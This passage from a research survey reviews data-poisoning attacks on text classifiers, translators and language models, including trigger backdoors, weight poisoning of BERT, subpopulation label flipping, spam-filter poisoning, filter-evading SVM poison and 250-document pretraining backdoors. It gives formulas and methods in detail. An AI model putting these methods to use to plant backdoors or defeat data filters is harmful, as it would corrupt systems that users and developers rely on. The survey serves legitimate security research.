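The paper's own results give this explanation little support. With the trigger left in the poison, translation reached 100% success with just over 30 examples, fewer than the 50 reported for sentiment. Text generation was the hardest task to steer, but it should have been the easiest if loose mappings were easier to poison, since almost anything can follow the words "Apple iPhone".

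Translation looked harder to attack than sentiment classification only when the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned examples, and the two tests then had different rules. Every poisoned review still had the label "positive", which was the output the attacker wanted, but the poisoned translations could not contain the word "hot", so the model had to learn an output that never appeared in the poison. The researchers relaxed this rule slightly by allowing "coffee". They also repeated the same poison several times to reach 150 examples. Deduplication like ParaCrawl's would have removed the copies, and with about 50 examples the attack was only beginning to work.

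Differences in difficulty are more likely due to the number of clean instances. "Eiskaffee" is presumably rare in the transcribed talks that made up the training set, so there was little to counteract the poison. The success of the black-box attacks on German-to-English translators depended largely on how many correct translations of the trigger were in the data. In the multilingual experiments by Wang and colleagues, numbers were the hardest words to attack. This fits the one-to-one explanation, because numbers have about as consistent a translation as any words do, but they also have the most clean instances. None of these experiments separates the two causes.

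An attacker can also add text to a translation without changing the rest of it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an English-to-German translator to add a fixed German sentence when the input contained a trigger. Once more than 0.6% of the 4.6 million training pairs were poisoned, or about 27,000 examples, three of their four kinds of trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time and lowered BLEU by less than 0.2. The fourth kind, rare near-synonyms, succeeded 73% of the time.

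### Poison in a pretrained model's parameters

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed how a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor that survives the user's fine-tuning.

Let $L_P$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and let $L_{FT}$ be the loss that the user will minimise. After one step of fine-tuning, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

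$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this quantity is positive and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised such conflicts while planting it, by minimising

$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker rarely has the user's data, but can estimate $L_{FT}$ from a public dataset for a similar task.

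Before this step, they replaced the embeddings of the triggers, which were meaningless strings such as "cf". They found ten words strongly associated with the target label, such as words of praise when the label is positive sentiment, and gave each trigger the average of those words' embeddings. Because the triggers rarely occur in the user's data, fine-tuning leaves their embeddings almost unchanged.

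The table gives success rates on BERT, a pretrained Transformer, after a user fine-tuned it on clean data. "Rougher" fine-tuning means larger training steps and smaller batches.

| Task | Attacker has the user's data | Attacker has similar data | Same, with rougher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 63.1% and 50.0–55.8% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.7–100% | 100% and 81.7–91.3% |
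| Spam | 57.8% | 60.5% | – |

The spam attack was the weakest, even with 30 triggers in each email. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains too many other obvious signs that it is spam, such as repeated offers of quick riches. The 60.5% is also less impressive than it looks, because that model's score on ordinary email fell from 99.0 to 68.8, a drop any user would have noticed. By contrast, the sentiment attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

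The attack also worked with the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb. The classifier labeled any negative review that mentioned one of them as positive, so a company could use this method to improve its apparent reputation. Kurita and colleagues tested the company names only for an attacker who has the user's data.

A reviewer looking for this attack has only millions of model weights to read. But the meaningless triggers stood out when the researchers tested every word in the vocabulary on the sentiment and toxicity models and looked for rare words that changed many labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes an attack designed to avoid both detection and erasure. It uses combinations of triggers to make them harder to find, and it poisons the model's lower layers because standard fine-tuning mostly changes the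 top ones. A single trigger still had less effect in long texts, and on film reviews the attack needed one about every ten words to work as well as it did on single sentences.

### Errors on a whole group of texts

An attacker can do without a trigger altogether and target a natural group of texts, such as comments about one religion. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the group by a filter $F$, where $F(x)=1$ if text $x$ belongs to it. If $f$ is the clean classifier and $f_p$ the poisoned one, the attacker wants a large value of

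$$\text{target damage}=P\big(f_p(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big)-P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big)$$

and a small value of the same difference for texts outside the group, which the paper calls collateral damage. The poison consists of genuine texts from the group with the wrong label. The classifier learns that texts of this kind have that label, and a reviewer sees ordinary texts that somebody seems to have labelled badly. An everyday phrase works in much the same way, since all the texts that mention James Bond also form a group.

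To find vulnerable groups, Jagielski and colleagues sorted film reviews into 100 clusters by how a model represented them. They attacked a sample of the clusters in a training set of 12,500 reviews. When they fine-tuned all of BERT and added two poisoned reviews for every clean one in a cluster, the error rate in the worst cluster rose by 50.6 percentage points, using about 260 poisoned reviews. The average rise over the five worst clusters was 30.3 points, and collateral damage to other reviews never exceeded one point. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean reviews, the error rate in the worst cluster rose by only 20.4 points.

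They also proved that some learners can't be defended. A classifier that labels each group using only that group's training examples has to follow the majority, so an attacker who supplies most of those examples controls the group's labels. Real classifiers don't work entirely like this, and in these experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero even when poison outnumbered clean examples two to one. The proof also leaves out human help, such as a carefully labelled test set that covers the group, which could expose the attack.

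Larger models may be more vulnerable because they can learn finer distinctions between groups. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in a set of internet comments and trained four sizes of BERT-type model to detect toxicity. With two flipped labels for every correct one in the target group, the attack did 45% more damage on average to the largest model than to the smallest. The difference was greatest for medium-sized groups. On one such group, 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, the attack lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2 percentage points and a bigger model's by 82. The attack had little effect on the smallest groups in any model, apparently because the models didn't learn a rule for the whole group. Very rare subjects therefore have some protection, but an attack could make a moderation system remove harmless posts about a mid-sized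 minority.

### One trigger across many tasks

A single language model can now do the work of many separate classifiers, so poisoning the training data for one task may affect others. Wan and colleagues poisoned three sentiment datasets and two toxicity datasets, then tested the models on 13 other classification tasks they had never trained on, including product reviews, insults and hate speech. When the training data included enough poisoned examples with deliberately wrong labels, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Accuracy on other texts didn't change. The models had apparently learned to treat the name as a positive signal in any task that asked for a favourable or unfavourable verdict.

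The choice of examples affected how far the error spread. With 100 poisoned examples, randomly chosen texts caused more errors than carefully selected ones on new sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%). On new toxicity tasks, the random texts caused far fewer (37.7% against 70.7%).

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the trigger cause failures on every kind of task, including summarising and answering questions. They added poisoned examples to a few dozen of 756 training tasks, with the trigger phrase as each example's answer. When the trigger appeared in a new task, scores fell by 39.3 points on average, and the outputs averaged two characters in length. Without the trigger, the model did slightly better than an unpoisoned one. The attack needed a variety of tasks, because the same number of poisoned examples concentrated in two tasks had almost no effect.

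These experiments gave mixed results on whether larger language models are easier to poison. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's chosen classification errors as the 770-million-parameter model, but in the attack on all tasks the 11-billion-parameter model was the most resistant. Sun and colleagues poisoned 12 newer models and found no consistent effect of size.

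The 2023 results may also apply to language models that moderate posts or judge other models' answers, since these also give favourable or unfavourable verdicts. A company whose name made such a judge more generous would have a lasting advantage. But Wan and colleagues trained fairly small models on about 5,000 examples, repeated ten times, so their results are weak evidence of how much poison a current system would need. In their 2025 experiments on toxicity, Beniwal, Panda and Singh used "cf", one of Kurita's strings, and found large differences even between models of the same generation.

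Research on defences still relies on older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the HiddenKiller sentence structure, and it poisons 10% of the texts outside the target class. An attacker who can only publish text or submit a few examples could rarely poison that large a share. Success against these triggers is also weak evidence that a defence would stop an attack that uses an ordinary name as the trigger and correctly labelled poisoned texts.

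## Poisoning that lowers a text classifier's overall accuracy

An attacker may not need false labels to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. In the SpamBayes attack by Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends the victim spam stuffed with ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these messages as spam and trains the filter on them, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. It then starts to filter out legitimate mail, which is full of those words. This helps the spammer because a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets the advertisements through.

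### How SpamBayes scores words

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let $s(w)$ be the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word $w$, and let $h(w)$ be the share of the legitimate messages that contain it. The basic score is

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}.$$

The filter then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, since there is little evidence about them. To classify a message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into one score with a standard statistical test. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is labelled "unsure".

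Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 100 spam messages that all contain the three words below. Without the adjustment for rare words, the scores change as follows:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| invoice | 100 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| turbine | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

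A message with only these three words would score 0.01 before the attack and 0.46 after it, so it would go from legitimate to unsure. "Meeting" changes little, because 100 spam messages are few compared with 1,000 legitimate ones. The score for "invoice" moves into the range that the filter ignores, so the word no longer lowers the message's score. Most of the increase comes from "turbine", which is an uncommon word. Real emails contain many uncommon words, including names and technical terms, and enough of them can raise a message's score above 0.9.

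Adding a word to the attack emails doesn't change the scores of other words, so the attacker does best to include every word that legitimate mail might contain. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible word.

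They varied the poison from 0.1% to 10% of the training set. With 1% poison in a set of 10,000 messages, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The ideal attack soon had it labelling all legitimate mail as spam. Barreno and colleagues later gave a breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is only about ten emails:

| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
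|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real messages.

### Blocking one expected message

Nelson and colleagues also describe a focused attack, which a contractor could use to block rivals' bids. The attacker fills the spam with words likely to appear in one future message, such as the names of a rival company and its products. The emails can be much shorter than a dictionary, but the attacker has to know something about the target.

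An attacker who can guess only some of the words in a legitimate email can still cause a spam filter to misclassify it. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a set of 5,000 messages and aimed them at 20 legitimate emails, one at a time. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. In later experiments with 1% poison, the filter labelled 94% of target messages as spam or unsure when the attacker guessed half the words, and 22% when the attacker guessed a tenth.

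### Reversed labels and optimised poison

SpamBayes scores every word separately, which makes it unusually easy to poison. Other linear classifiers also give each word a weight, but they learn all the weights together. The usual example is the support vector machine (SVM). For a text with word counts $x$, a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and weights $\theta$, it minimises the hinge loss

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x).$$

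A text that the SVM classifies correctly by a safe margin has zero loss and no influence on the weights. Any other text changes the weights in the direction $yx$, so a word that occurs five times has five times the effect of a word that occurs once.

The simplest way to poison such a classifier is label flipping, which means giving real texts the wrong label. It is weak because the attacker can't craft the texts themselves, and the training set usually contains many similar texts with the right label. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried it on an SVM spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus. They even let the attacker pick texts from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the training data. With 3% poison, the error rate rose by only 2 percentage points.

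An attacker who can choose the word counts as well can do much more. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked an SVM trained on 25,000 IMDB film reviews containing 89,527 distinct words. Their method finds the poison example that the current classifier gets most badly wrong, updates the classifier as if it had trained on that example, and repeats until the budget runs out. The attacker is approximately solving

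$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\;\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples and $F$ is the set of examples that the developer's filter would accept. This replaces the loss on test data, which is hard to optimise, with the loss on the training data, including the poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that 3% poison, or 750 fake reviews, raised the error rate on the IMDB dataset from 12% to 23%, despite an idealised filter that discarded anything too far from the true average of its class. No real developer could have such a filter, since it requires knowing which data is clean. With the same filter, the error rate on two image datasets stayed at or below 4% even with 30% poison. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the huge vocabulary of the reviews. Most words have little to do with whether a review is favourable,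 so an attacker has many ways to build examples that pass the filter. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) similarly links IMDB's vulnerability to poorly separated classes and to how strongly poison examples can affect the classifier.

Koh and colleagues explain that 3% poison can cause 11 points of extra error because the hinge loss has no upper limit. One poison example that the classifier gets very badly wrong can therefore outweigh many ordinary reviews. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, the same amount of poison could add only about 3 points of error, at least on the training set.

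### Poison that passes the filters

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past five filters that developers could use in practice. One discards examples far from the average of their class, and another does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. A third discards examples far from their nearest neighbours, a fourth discards those that a trained classifier fits badly, and a fifth discards those that don't share the main patterns in the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

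The researchers got past the nearest-neighbour filter by bunching the poison together, since an odd example doesn't look isolated if it has several near-copies beside it. Bunching barely weakens the attack. They proved that, for an SVM with two classes and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of two distinct examples can have the same effect as a more varied set. Deduplication would remove exact copies, but the attacker can vary them slightly.

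To get past the filter that looks for badly fitted examples, they first chose the weights they wanted the developer to end up with, which they call decoy parameters. Good decoys make many errors on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. Training stops when the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so the attacker looks for poison that satisfies

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};x,y)=0,$$

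with the penalty for complicated classifiers included in the loss. The attacker can also require the decoy to fit the poison well, so that the poison won't look suspicious after training. On the Enron data, this method took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the error rate to 17%. Another of their new attacks, which adjusts the poison step by step, took 286 minutes to do the same.

Adding decoys to the 2017 method gave the strongest results. The table lists error rates with 3% poison, and the last two rows are results against whichever filter worked best.

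| Attack | Data | Filter | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Enron | Distance from class average | 3% | About 5% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | IMDB | Idealised | 12% | 23% |
| Koh and colleagues | IMDB | Any of the five | 12% | 29% |
| Koh and colleagues | Enron | Any of the five | 3% | 24% |

The attacker in these experiments has big advantages, such as knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training method. When the developer used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly than the attacker expected, the filter for badly fitted examples greatly reduced the damage, though the other four still failed. The poison also consists of word counts that may not match any grammatical review, so a human reader might well notice it.

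### Why broad damage costs more than one error

An attack on overall accuracy has to counteract the whole clean training set, whereas a targeted attack may have little clean data about its chosen inputs to counteract. The James Bond attack by Wallace and colleagues succeeded every time with poison making up 0.07% of the training data. Koh and colleagues used 3% and knew everything about the developer's system, but the classifier they poisoned still got 71% of reviews right. The two studies used different models, so these percentages give only a rough idea of how much more poison an attack on overall accuracy needs.

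The SpamBayes attack needed to poison only 1% of the messages, but those messages were so long that they made up a far larger share of the text.

Neural networks are harder to damage in this way. The attacks on SVMs depend on calculating which solution training will reach, which is possible because an SVM has one best solution. A network can reach many solutions, and Koh and colleagues point out that poison designed for one random starting point might fail for another. They left open whether their attacks would work on networks. A large network may also be able to memorise a few strange examples without changing its answers to ordinary ones. Koh and colleagues' experiments give this idea some indirect support, because the attacks generally did more harm to SVMs with a stronger penalty on complexity, which makes it harder to fit both the poison and the clean data.

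Work on fine-tuned language models has used much heavier poisoning. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes a test on RoBERTa, fine-tuned on IMDB reviews, with a poisoning level of 40%, more than ten times the level Koh and colleagues used. An outsider could rarely control so many labels. Souly and colleagues and Sun and colleagues recently planted specific behaviours in language models, so their experiments are of little use for estimating how much poison it would take to make such a model classify badly overall.

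Broad damage is also easy to notice. Developers normally measure accuracy on held-back labelled data before release, and anyone with an earlier version to compare would notice the error rate rising from 12% to 29%. They would notice even if the held-back data came from the same poisoned collection, because 97% of it would still be clean. But a developer working with a new dataset might not realise that 29% is abnormally high.

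Barreno and colleagues showed that broad damage is much easier to detect than a targeted error. They tested each new email by adding it to small trial training sets and counting how many other messages the filter then got wrong. This check caught every email from the dictionary attacks, and once those emails were removed, the filter again recognised 95% of legitimate mail. It caught only 7% to 25% of the emails from the focused attack, which did little harm to any message except the target.

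### Classifiers that keep learning

Checks before release give less protection to a system that keeps retraining on its users' data. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the email its staff receive. An attacker can then add to the training set by sending them email. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes may not prevent this, because the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter misclassifies.

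Automatic retraining may also put a damaged filter into use before anyone has measured its accuracy. The developer needs a steady supply of recent, correctly labelled mail to check each version, because both spam and ordinary mail change over time. User complaints are a slow substitute because people rarely look in their spam folders and may not know what they have missed. Attackers do try to influence such filters. Bursztein described campaigns against Gmail in which spammers reported their own messages as "not spam".

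A poisoning attack may do harm even if the developer notices it at once. If the developer rejects the poisoned update, the old spam filter stays in place and gradually falls behind new kinds of spam. To train a better one, the developer has to find the poisoned examples, and the five detection methods tested by Koh and colleagues couldn't do that reliably.

### Text that models can't learn from

This kind of poisoning can also protect people. Authorship attribution classifies texts by writer, and a model trained on signed posts can help identify a whistle-blower who writes anonymously. In *UPTON*, Wang, Le and Lee (2022) propose that publishing platforms slightly alter their users' signed posts before releasing them, so that a model trained on the posts learns the wrong styles. They call such text unlearnable, by analogy with the altered images known as unlearnable examples.

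The platform trains its own attribution model and uses it to find small changes, mostly synonym swaps, that make a post look like someone else's work. The post keeps its true author's name. The method is effective because it moves all of one author's posts towards the style of a single other author who already writes similarly. If Alice's posts now look like Bob's, a snooper's model trained on them learns to associate Bob's style with Alice and will tend to attribute Bob's anonymous writing to her. In a published example, the only change to a comment was from "very" to "really".

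The table shows how often RoBERTa identified the author of an unaltered text, depending on the share of its training texts that the platform had altered.

| Collection | None altered | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion articles | 76.9% | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| Film reviews, 10 authors | 98.7% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Film reviews, 62 authors | 95.2% | 49.4% | 43.0% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
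| Enron emails | 89.9% | 54.8% | 38.1% | 32.2% | 34.6% |

Wang, Le and Lee found that altering a quarter of the training text, the smallest share they tested, reduced accuracy considerably. The early methods for images, by contrast, weakened markedly when as little as 20% of the training data was clean. The order of training may explain part of the difference. In the runs with 25% to 75% altered text, the snooper's model learned from clean posts before the altered ones, and Xu and colleagues found that translation models can largely forget clean examples during later training.

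Two simpler ways of choosing the changes had almost no effect in those runs. One made each post look like the work of any other author, and the other picked a random author for each post. Even with 75% of the texts altered, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed within about 1.3 points of its original level. This is fairly direct evidence that a modern network can tolerate a lot of scattered corruption, and that a broad attack on one needs coordination. UPTON depends on the platform's access to everybody's posts, so a single writer can't use it alone.

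Spelling correction doesn't remove the protection, since the substituted words are correctly spelled. Wang, Le and Lee ran a neural spelling corrector over two collections and then trained an attribution model on the corrected text. Accuracy on the opinion articles was 40.6%, compared with 29.4% and 35.6% for the two models trained without correction. On the film reviews by 10 authors, it was 24.7%, compared with 39.0% and 34.8%. Accuracy rose on the articles but fell on the reviews, so these results don't show that correction reliably helps the snooper.

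The protection is far from complete. With 62 possible authors, random guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time, so a model that is right 31% of the time is still dangerous to someone who needs to stay anonymous. The snooper also develops the model and can test it on texts whose authors are known. If accuracy collapses after training on new posts, the snooper can go back to the older model, and the platform can't recall the clean posts that trained it.

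## Poisoning that degrades translation and text generation broadly

To degrade a translation model's output broadly, an attacker has to outweigh its entire clean training set, as with a classifier. No one seems to have published an experiment that attempts this by poisoning a parallel corpus. Attacks on translation data aim to cause specific errors, and Wang and colleagues (2021) treated a drop in translation quality as something that might reveal the attacker.

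Research on models that write program code has a similar gap. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 papers and listed only one under availability poisoning. In the one listed paper, Schuster and colleagues used triggers, some of them very common code patterns, to make a model suggest insecure code. Because the attacker chooses the error, the effect is closer to that of an integrity attack.

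The best evidence on translators therefore comes from research on accidental noise.

### Noise in a parallel corpus

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, inspected 200 German–English sentence pairs from the raw ParaCrawl corpus, before strict filtering. They judged only 23% acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both were in the same language, and in another 4% the target sentence was an exact copy of the source.

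They then made artificial noise of each type, added it to a clean training set of about 83 million tokens per language, and trained German-to-English translation systems on the result. The systems were recurrent networks, a design older than the Transformer. The system trained only on the clean data scored 27.2 BLEU. The columns show the amount of added noise relative to the clean corpus.

| Added noise | BLEU at 5% | BLEU at 20% | BLEU at 100% |
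|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Shuffled German words | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Shuffled English words | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| French in place of German | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| French in place of English | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| English copied to the German side | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| German copied to the English side | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Raw ParaCrawl | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

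Most of the noise did little harm. Even when misaligned pairs made up half of the training data, the score fell by only 1.9 points, probably because randomly misaligned pairs contain no consistent pattern. The German word for "house" appears opposite a different wrong sentence each time, so the errors largely cancel out, while the correct pairs reinforce the same translation.

German sentences copied to the English side were far more damaging. Adding copied sentences equal to 5% of the clean corpus lowered the score by 9.6 points, and with 20% the translator returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged, in German.

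### Why copying spreads

Copying is a single rule that fits every sentence, and once a model has begun to copy, it can predict each following word almost perfectly. A rough calculation shows how this could let a small share of copies take over. With 5% noise, copies make up about 4.8% of the training pairs, so suppose the model gives copying a probability of 0.048 at the start of a sentence. Suppose also that in a normal translation of 20 tokens, the model gives the best token a probability of 0.8 at each step, because there are usually several good ways to continue. Then

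$$P(\text{copy})\approx 0.048\times 1^{20}=0.048,$$

$$P(\text{best translation})\approx 0.952\times 0.8^{20}\approx 0.011.$$

The model assigns most of the probability to translations as a group, but the copy is about four times as probable as any single translation. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable complete one, so they would output the copy.

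Other results fit this explanation. Khayrallah and Koehn cite a 2018 study by Ott and colleagues in which copies were less than 2% of the training data but appeared disproportionately often in beam search output. The problem was worse in wider searches, which consider more candidates. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the damage to overfitting, because their systems trained on noisy data improved early in training and then got worse as they learned to copy.

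Adding English sentences copied to the German side also trained the model to copy its input, but did almost no harm. The model could learn to limit copying to English input, which never appeared in the test.

When half of the English side of the training data was French, the translator produced French for only 6.7% of the test sentences. Khayrallah and Koehn think this is because the French data covered different subjects from the test, whereas the copied German came from the clean corpus itself. An attacker could choose French text on the right subjects, so deliberate poison of this type might cause more than the 2.2-point loss they measured.

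Copies may also explain most of the damage from raw ParaCrawl. Adding as much raw ParaCrawl as there was clean data lowered the score by 9.9 points. About 4% of its pairs were exact copies, close to the 5% that lowered the score by 9.6 points on their own. The same raw data raised the score of an older statistical translation system, which assembles its output from a table of phrases, by 1.2 points.

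An attack based on copying would need a lot of text, since the smallest amount tested in these experiments, 5% of the clean corpus, was about 4 million tokens in each language. Exact copies are easy to filter out. Near-copies are harder, and Khayrallah and Koehn warn that language identification is unreliable on short sentences, but a filter as strict as ParaCrawl's would probably remove much of this poison.

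### Newer translators and random corruption

A more recent experiment suggests that translators with the architecture of a language model also tolerate random noise. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained small decoder-only models, with about 133 million parameters, to translate English into German. They used up to 2 million ParaCrawl pairs and corrupted between 0% and 50% of them by blanking out half the tokens. For a fixed model size, they fitted the test loss with

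$$L=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $Q$ is the share of uncorrupted pairs, and $B$, $E$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Lower quality acts like a smaller dataset, with an effective size of

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}.$$

For translation, $\gamma$ was about 0.17 and $\beta$ about 0.25, so corrupting half the pairs did about as much harm as deleting 38% of them. A corrupted pair was still slightly better than none. For models trained to predict the next token of English text, with random words swapped in as noise, the same calculation shows that corrupting half the data was equivalent to deleting it.

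In the 2018 experiments, adding copied German made the score collapse even though all the clean data was still there. Subramanyam and colleagues didn't test copied text, and they measured loss instead of BLEU, so their results can't show whether newer translation models would resist it. A low average loss wouldn't show that either, because a model can give copying a small probability and still choose it in beam search.

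### Poison and the quality of ordinary text

The closest study of broad damage to language models is by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They pre-trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison. In one version, a trigger was followed by random characters, and in the other by French. They compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way and measured the relative rise in perplexity, $\Delta$, on ordinary text without the trigger. It followed an approximate power law in the poison's share of the tokens, $\varepsilon$:

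$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent matters to an attacker with a small budget. If $a=2$, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage, but if $a=1$ it does a tenth. A standard argument predicts 2. Suppose clean training ends at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, with curvature $H$, and let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the poison and the clean text at that point. Poison moves the parameters by about

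$$-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,$$

and near the bottom of a valley, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved.

Halder and colleagues found non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training length. They suggest that rare patterns are responsible. In their simplified mathematical model, when a pattern has many clean examples, these dilute the poison, and the damage grows with $\varepsilon^2$. When a pattern has only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate it, and the damage grows with $\varepsilon$ for poison of a given strength. This resembles a translation collision on a rare phrase. The researchers treat the step from this model to real language models as a hypothesis.

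This evidence suggests that an attacker who wants to worsen all of a model's output must poison a certain share of the training data, so a larger corpus requires more poison. But all of the poison contained a trigger, so a model can learn to limit the bad behaviour to text with the trigger. Poison without a trigger might do more harm to ordinary text.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

An attacker who only wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger needs far less. To find out how much, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pre-trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, had half or double that ratio. The training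 sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably degraded.

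With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The simple formula for translation collisions gives one reason to expect this, because it depends only on examples that contain the trigger. The clean text in these experiments never contained the trigger, so all of those examples were poisoned, however large the corpus was. The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few, which must depend on how quickly a model learns.

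The experiments on switching from English to German support the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues resumed pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many appeared in the same batch, the group of examples used for one training update. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

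When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on poisoned data, the language-switching attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data, though a different training recipe can change it a great deal. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors".

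### Tests of the near-constant count in 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, an open model. No run reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the study is a weaker test of whether dataset size matters than the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which covered a hundredfold range. It still shows that a more complicated behaviour can take many more than 250 poisoned examples.

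When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones in these runs, the model also began to misbehave without the trigger, which made the attack easy to notice. That would defeat the purpose of a hidden backdoor, but it would suit an attacker who wanted to degrade the model for all users.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that only about 23 examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough in a related 7-billion-parameter model. Both attacks trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model.

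An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. With the trigger, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found success rates from 3% to 80% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most experiments choose poisoned examples at random, so a careful attacker might need fewer than those experiments suggest.

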